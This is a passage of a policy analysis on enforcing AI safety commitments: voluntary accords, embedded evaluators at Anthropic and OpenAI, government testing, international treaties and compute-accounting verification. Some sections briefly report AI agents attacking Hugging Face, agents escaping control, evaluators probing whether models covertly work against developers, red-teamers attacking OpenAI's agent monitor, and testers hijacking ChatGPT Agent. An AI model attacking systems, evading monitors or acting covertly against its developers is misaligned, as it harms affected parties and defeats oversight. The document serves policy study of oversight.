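The board committee may also be a weak check on a powerful chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The law professor Stavros Gadinis writes that this board was designed as the check on Altman and "dissolved on contact with him" (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

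The accord sets no penalty for a breach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, nobody would have a duty to respond, and outsiders might never hear about it.

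### How a voluntary pledge could become enforceable

American courts usually enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives something in exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing for their audits. A judge would also struggle to decide whether a company's controls were "robust". Turning a joint statement into law takes a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises, so a president's signature is not enough. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering doing so.

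Until then, parts of the accord could become enforceable through laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as securities law, which punishes companies that mislead investors. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, an investor can sue over a materially false statement, but must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter. If a company sells shares to the public with a materially false registration statement, buyers can recover losses from it without proving intent. This matters for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Courts tend to dismiss a word like "robust" as sales talk, but a statement that an independent evaluator reviewed the company's controls in 2026 is specific enough to be proved true or false.

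Consumer-protection law works similarly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It usually begins with an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it, as when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. But Gadinis notes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The FTC is therefore unlikely to pursue a signatory if the president objects.

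State attorneys general can sue without his permission. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a company wrote its promises about evaluators into the safety plan it publishes under SB 53, those promises would bind it until it removed them.

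Government contracts could go further, because an agency can write the four layers into its terms for buying AI and end the contract after a breach. If the company had lied about its audits to get paid, the False Claims Act would allow damages of three times the government's loss. If a court treated the whole payment on a $50 million contract as lost, the damages would be $150 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. However, the government can waive its own terms, and it may use its buying power for other ends, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic.

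Securities and consumer law mainly punish dishonesty rather than dangerous conduct. A company that openly drops a safety pledge therefore faces much less legal risk under these laws than one that drops it in secret.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped a pledge in this way in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise was never absolute, and a later version of the policy let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without them, as long as it acknowledged the risk publicly.

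Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had hoped, and that governments had not acted as it had expected.

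Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Making a pause depend on having a lead also weakens the pledge. The original was valuable because it might hold even when stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close behind, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from the pledge.

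Anthropic's argument about competition is still serious, and it applies to any promise a company makes alone. If the benefits of a pause depend on others pausing too, a company that keeps its word may lose ground to its competitors and achieve little. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023. Its board could approve the change without any outside body's consent, so the policy bound the company only as long as its leaders agreed with it.

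Under the new version, outsiders can see and check more of Anthropic's reasoning about risk than before, but Anthropic has promised less about what it will do if the risk is high. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on models automating research and development, and published its original review along with an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of the August report, published in October and November.

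### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and the company said days later that its assessors should have "editorial independence."

The companies then negotiated terms with evaluators they had chosen themselves. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publication, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of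 reports.

Anthropic's eventual agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

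OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal. The other two agreements compare with Anthropic's as follows:

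| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough |
| **Access** | Like the company's risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models, periods and questions | Selected models, tests and documents |
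| **Staff interviews** | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Employees approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| **Publication** | No company veto; limited redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence | No public results on internal-only models |

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts about six weeks. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

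These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

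OpenAI described the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent evaluator and does not mention employee-like access. OpenAI had made two promises on this subject, and it could cite the accord, which was the easier one to meet.

By December, the METR team was working inside Anthropic, but most of OpenAI's program had only begun. METR had reported in October that, under an earlier arrangement, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

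#### When access amounts to oversight

An evaluator can have a lot of access and still provide little oversight. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous. Restrictions on publishing add to the problem. Suppose a team with full access would find 60% of serious failures. If the company withholds half of the relevant records, that falls to 30%. If redactions then hide a third of those findings, the public learns of only 20% of serious failures. The team can advise the company to fix the failures it cannot disclose, but it cannot create outside pressure to do so.

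The company's power to choose its evaluators matters for the same reason. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But even an evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic depends on the company to invite it back. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

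### The government's testing centre

A public body could avoid this dependence. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, which grew out of an institute that the Biden administration founded. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

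Voluntary access has helped uncover security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers found two flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

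The centre has since lost much of its public role. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, under which the government would review new models through a voluntary framework. Days later, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The framework was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

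In October CNA relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

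Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money by putting it closer to Trump. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, but the reports do not show that anyone has done so.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether that fear is justified. During the June dispute over Fable 5, outsiders could have checked Anthropic's account of what the centre thought of Anthropic's safeguards if the centre had published an assessment. Some details of a dangerous weakness have to stay secret, but the centre could still publish its overall conclusion and say what it had left out, as METR can at Anthropic.

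### Independent auditors or a public regulator

Gadinis concludes from *Trump v. Slaughter* that a new federal AI agency would have the same weakness as CAISSI, because the president could dismiss its head at will. He proposes a private board to write standards for AI developers and independent auditors to check that each developer meets them.

His model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and insiders ran it for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their links to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require their standards. A board of regulators can veto appointments to the standard-setting board but has no other power over it.

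A private board could draw on the companies' expertise and would not change its rules with each election. But the accounting example shows how much such a board needs the state. Insiders gave up control because a regulator withheld something they wanted, and companies follow accounting standards because the law requires audited accounts. After private auditing failed badly at the energy company Enron, Congress created a public body in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI developers are under no comparable pressure, since they can leave the board over a standard they dislike or replace an auditor they dislike.

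A public regulator can demand records from an unwilling company, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, and punish a refusal. A regulator is also a better choice than a voluntary arrangement when a finding would seriously harm the company, because that is when voluntary arrangements are most likely to fail. The risk is that politicians will use these powers against companies they dislike or to protect those they favour. The treatment of CAISI and Anthropic in 2026 makes this a practical concern in the United States.

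Congress could combine the two by requiring every large developer to undergo an audit against standards from an independent board, having someone other than the developer assign the auditor, and making the auditor publish its conclusions. State attorneys general as well as federal officials could ask courts to enforce these duties, so a president could not protect a company just by telling one agency not to enforce them.

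## International AI agreements already made

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, imposes legal duties on the states that join it. The agreement that the United States and China announced in September 2026 sets up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but it depends on the two presidents keeping their word. Neither agreement lets an international body count anyone's compute or decide who may use a model.

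### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its members negotiated the convention on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Their foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024. The treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and takes a risk-based approach, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

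Each party must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights. It must have AI systems assessed for risks, give people harmed by a system a way to complain, and protect privacy and equal treatment. It must also take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine courts or democratic institutions, so a government that tries and fails has still complied. Each party must consider whether any use of AI needs a ban, but it decides that for itself.

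The treaty places weaker obligations on states for companies that act on their own account, which include almost all developers of advanced models. A state must address the risks these companies create, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with governments, including the United States, that did not want the treaty to cover companies fully. States must declare their choice, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so the treaty mostly repeats duties that developers selling in Europe already had.

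A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these activities must still respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments will usually decide for themselves what counts as national security, and they are likely to include some of the uses that most threaten rights, such as mass surveillance by an intelligence service.

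The treaty also exempts research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which the AI Act may not cover. But the treaty would only require the government concerned to address such tests, and would not give anyone from another country access to the laboratory.

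### How the treaty deals with a breach

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments that have joined, will monitor how it works. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments and hold public hearings. It cannot inspect a developer, order a state to change its law or impose a fine. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, so the conference will often rely on governments to report their own breaches.

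Each party must also have an independent national body that oversees compliance. This body could be a better check than the conference, because a national regulator can have the legal power to demand records and the conference does not. But the government that might break the treaty also decides how much money and authority the regulator gets.

If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. Neither can take the other to court under the treaty without its consent. A party can leave at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends.

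Some people could get more help from older law. Anyone in a Council of Europe member state can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding, if a government's use of AI violates the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's agreements also bind its member states, so the Commission could take one to the EU's Court of Justice for ignoring the AI treaty. Neither route works against the United States, Canada or Japan.

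### Two years of signatures

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The Council of Europe (2026) dates the ratification to 15 May. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, and the Dutch database still lists its signature. China and Russia have not signed.

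In the autumn of 2026, the world's first binding AI treaty was not yet in force, so its main duties did not bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from members. If the last one arrived on 15 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May, and the EU's first report would be due by the spring of 2029. Until the treaty takes effect, signatories have only a weak duty not to defeat its purpose, and a state can end that duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

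### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, as Xi's state visit ended, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents.

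The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports what the White House fact sheet contained, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives its date for the next exchange. The Chinese news site Caixin summarised the agreement in Chinese alongside a commentary by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology:

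| | White House version | Chinese version, as Caixin summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Channel** | For incidents involving "super intelligence" | For incidents related to AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported a weaker statement from Beijing, that it valued Washington's use of the term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If either side adopted that meaning, it could say that an accident with an ordinary model fell outside the channel. That reading would be strained, since Trump uses the term for AI in general, but no published definition rules it out.

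The White House did not define an incident or name the agencies that would run the channel (Arab48, 2026). It also gave no starting date and did not specify what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, 2026). Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

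Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side in the talks with China, has suggested that they should address AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

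Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank's computers and takes nothing. Nobody has said publicly whether a channel between the two governments would cover this, whether the US government would have to report it or only answer if asked, or whether it would have to name the model. The US government might not know about the break-in, and it can share only what companies have noticed and passed on. Developers in California report serious incidents to a state office, but no general federal law requires them to tell the federal government.

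#### The meetings of November 2026

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the second session of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had chaired the first in September, and the two sides had been discussing the agenda and participants for the next. The report came out before that date, so it does not establish that the session happened or produced anything.

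Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

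Trump and Xi's agreement to keep military AI under human control did not appear in any written statement from their meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites China's official news agency. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version goes further, but China's own account of the meeting does not confirm the additional part. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed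 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

#### AI talks run by trade officials

US and Chinese trade teams now handle most of the AI talks between the two governments. Fudan University's CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, considers this practical because the teams meet often and have a stable way of working. It expects the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Regular contact is useful, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could stop the talks on safety. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

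On 16 November, the United States tightened its rules on renting AI chips. China objected, but the presidents still met three days later, which was a fairly encouraging first sign. However, Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that competition could overshadow the dialogue and criticises China for not setting out a clear agenda of its own.

### Whether the dialogue fits the US refusal

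The dialogue fits most versions of Washington's rejection of global governance, because it creates no body that can give orders and Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States accepted international dialogue. It fits less well with his claim in New Delhi to reject global governance "totally". If the two leading AI powers agree to keep humans in charge of major military operations, they have accepted a shared limit on AI, even if it is informal.

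Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. This came out on the day of his speech in Shenzhen against "globalist" regulation. The two statements are compatible if he meant each country should write its own rules.

China describes the same talks differently. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and asked for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Both governments can keep their own descriptions as long as they only exchange information. That would be harder if their exchange on testing produced a common standard, because other countries might then have to follow a rule they had no part in writing.

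### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report summarising research on AI's risks and benefits, which may inform policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, scientists and civil society groups. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

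Neither body can make rules or demand records. The panel must rely on published research and what developers choose to disclose, so it will know least about models that companies use only internally. The United States still objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, so it resists at least one body that can only publish, as well as bodies that could give orders.

### What agreements without penalties can do

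An agreement can hold without penalties when each side already wants to keep it. If an American AI agent attacks a Chinese network by accident, both governments want Beijing to know it was an accident. The gain from staying silent (G in the earlier condition for breaking a promise) may be negative, because silence could bring retaliation. This reasoning fails when a report would reveal a secret military system or a lead over the other side, and those may be the incidents the other government most needs to hear about.

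The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, shows how such a channel can work. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet Union could see American aircraft in the Mediterranean and might have thought they were joining the war, so the United States used the hotline to explain that they were going to help a damaged American ship.

The AI channel between the United States and China is useless if neither government answers it, and neither has published any duty to do so. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks with the United States, along with talks on climate change, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

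A non-binding promise can also give critics something to quote. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, which included human rights pledges but created no legal duties. Soviet dissidents formed groups to record violations, and Western governments raised their findings at later conferences. The reputational damage to the Soviet government did not protect the dissidents. The authorities imprisoned many of them, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. Historians disagree about how much the pledges weakened Soviet rule. The dissidents could quote a published text, but anyone accusing China or the United States of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would have only Bessent's interview.

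The closest precedent is the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Washington had also threatened sanctions shortly before the two presidents met. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The promise may have helped for a while, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the indictments and threatened sanctions.

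Making an agreement legally binding does not guarantee better results. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance usually worked, while most others did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Cause and effect are hard to establish in such studies because governments often join treaties they already meant to follow. Still, the finding is discouraging for the Council of Europe's convention, a human rights treaty with no means of punishing a breach.

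The dialogue could do more for trust if the two governments published a short list of events that they would always report, named an office on each side to take the calls, and tested the line regularly. If one side missed a test, the other would at least know. These steps would not reveal a training run that a government had decided to hide, because the channel relies on each state to report its own activity.

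## Checking a treaty by accounting for AI compute

A treaty that limited AI training would need checks that work even when a government lies about what its laboratories are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not gone through formal peer review, describes how such checks might work. States would declare their large computing clusters and what each one had run. Inspectors would check that permitted work accounted for nearly all the computing those clusters could have done, and that there were no undeclared large clusters.

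### What inspectors would need to establish

The scheme covers only work that takes thousands of high-end AI chips several months. Chips are easier to account for than the other things AI needs, because electricity has countless other uses, and algorithms and training data take up very little space. This high threshold keeps inspectors away from ordinary computers. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, so a treaty that tried to control tens of AI chips would also have to account for gaming cards. But a state could run a dangerous model on a small scale without the inspectors noticing.

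Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four claims:

- The declared work took place as declared. A state might describe a run that never happened to cover for one that did.
- The declared work followed the rules. A state might honestly declare a run on banned biological data and hope that nobody looks closely.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- No undeclared large clusters exist, either inside known data centres or elsewhere.

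If all four claims are true, no large-scale compute went to a forbidden use. But a cheating state will choose whichever breach inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state would build a hidden cluster, and the treaty's real detection rate would be 30%. A state could also split a forbidden run evenly between a declared cluster and a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit used in each check.

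### Six layers of evidence

The paper proposes six sets of methods, which it calls layers. Each layer, if fully built, would test all four claims, so inspectors using several would have a backup if one failed.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is an approved version. That software could keep a signed record of the code and data behind each model, which would expose false declarations and secret work on declared clusters. To deal with hidden clusters, manufacturers would have to build chips that stop working without a valid licence. Nvidia and other designers already offer some of this technology. Their Confidential Computing features let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can copy, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried using this to test a model confidentially.

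However, researchers regularly break security features of this kind. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Many hardware flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. American inspectors would also have to trust security features in chips that Chinese companies designed, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust those in Nvidia's chips.

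Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them and fit them to existing machines. The second layer is network taps, which copy a random sample of the data sent between chips or servers. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so traffic that did not fit the declared job would be evidence of a false declaration or a secret run. Tapping every link would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, and researchers still have to work out how to match traffic to a job reliably. The taps also need unencrypted traffic or the decryption key, which could make the cluster easier to spy on.

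The third layer combines sensors with repeat calculations. Sensors measure each chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals to estimate its total work. Inspectors then re-run random segments of the declared work on computers they trust. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one. If only one segment in a hundred were false, the chance would fall to 26%. Simple power meters already exist, but there are no good methods yet for estimating the number of operations from their readings, and precise results might require a sensor on every chip.

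Taps and sensors cannot find undeclared clusters. To cover these, both layers rely on tracking chips from factory to destruction, or on sealed servers that work only with a licence.

The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme, the fourth layer, could detect any type of breach, because large AI projects involve many staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting informants by having staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their government could not tell who had talked. Interviews, the fifth layer, might also reveal a breach if staff who meant to keep it secret contradicted each other. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse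 them.

The last layer is national intelligence, including spies, intercepted messages and hacking. States already use it, and it doesn't need the cooperation of the state being monitored, but other countries may find its evidence hard to check.

States could start using these three layers with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picked a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Such a team could defeat all three at once, so counting them as three of six separate layers overstates their independence. They will also get weaker if AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people need to know about a project.

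### A worked ledger

Suppose a state declares a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation. By the hardware formula used for legal thresholds, the cluster performs about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. The inspectors' ledger might look like this:

| Entry | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Work the cluster could do in 30 days | 10.37 × 10^25 |
| Declared training run | 6.00 × 10^25 |
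| Declared use by customers | 2.50 × 10^25 |
| Declared experiments | 0.83 × 10^25 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1.04 × 10^25** |

The missing 10% of compute could be due to idle time, broken chips or a poor estimate, but it is also enough for a secret training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

How much error a treaty can allow depends on how long a hidden run would then take:

**T = F / (e × R)**

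T is the time in days, F is the compute the hidden run needs, e is the share of the cluster's work that may go unexplained, and R is the cluster's daily work, here about 3.46 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Share unexplained | Hidden run of 10^24 FLOP | Hidden run of 10^25 FLOP | Hidden run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 5% | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
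| 0.1% | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |

Accounting with a 1% error might be tolerable if only training runs of 10^26 FLOP were dangerous, but it would be useless for detecting runs of 10^24 FLOP. The error also matters more as a country acquires more chips. An unexplained 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips if the country has 100,000, but 10,000 chips if it has a million.

Inspectors can detect smaller diversions by averaging their estimates over several months. If their monthly estimates are off by about 1% in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the nine-month average is off by only about a third of a percent. A state that diverted 1% of its compute every month would then stand out. But averaging won't correct systematic errors, such as misjudging the chips' efficiency in the same direction every month.

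Efficiency is the hardest figure to estimate, because utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the software. If the state in the example secretly improves its software and reaches 44% utilisation, its cluster can do 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. The state can then declare and carry out 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP of permitted work and have 10^25 FLOP left for a secret run. Inspectors who assume 40% utilisation will find all the compute accounted for. If they assume 44% instead, they will detect the missing compute, but they will also find 9% missing from an honest state that runs at 40%.

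Baker and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the work done, each with a drawback. Inspectors could count the hours that chips were active and assume that the state used them efficiently, as in the example. They could infer the number of operations from power use. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so inspectors would have to limit this repetition, which would slow training for honest states too. Or they could compare each chip's power use and traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. This could expose secretly improved software, because a more efficient program would probably produce a different pattern. It is not yet clear whether a state could fake the expected pattern.

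A gap in the compute ledger would rarely prove a breach, so inspectors need responses short of an accusation. They could ask for an explanation, then examine the suspect cluster more closely, and in an extreme case demand that the state switch it off during the investigation. The treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, because a state with something to hide would otherwise stop answering.

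### The comparison with nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked accounts of this kind for decades, and Baker and colleagues took its approach as their starting point. It asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors calculate

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

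The result is almost never exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some plutonium sticks to the equipment. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a shortfall of 206 kg at its Tokai plant, about 3% of all the plutonium separated there since 1977. It later cut the figure to 59 kg by revising its estimates of waste and decay. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras that show whether someone has tampered with them, and inspects plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could do both at data centres.

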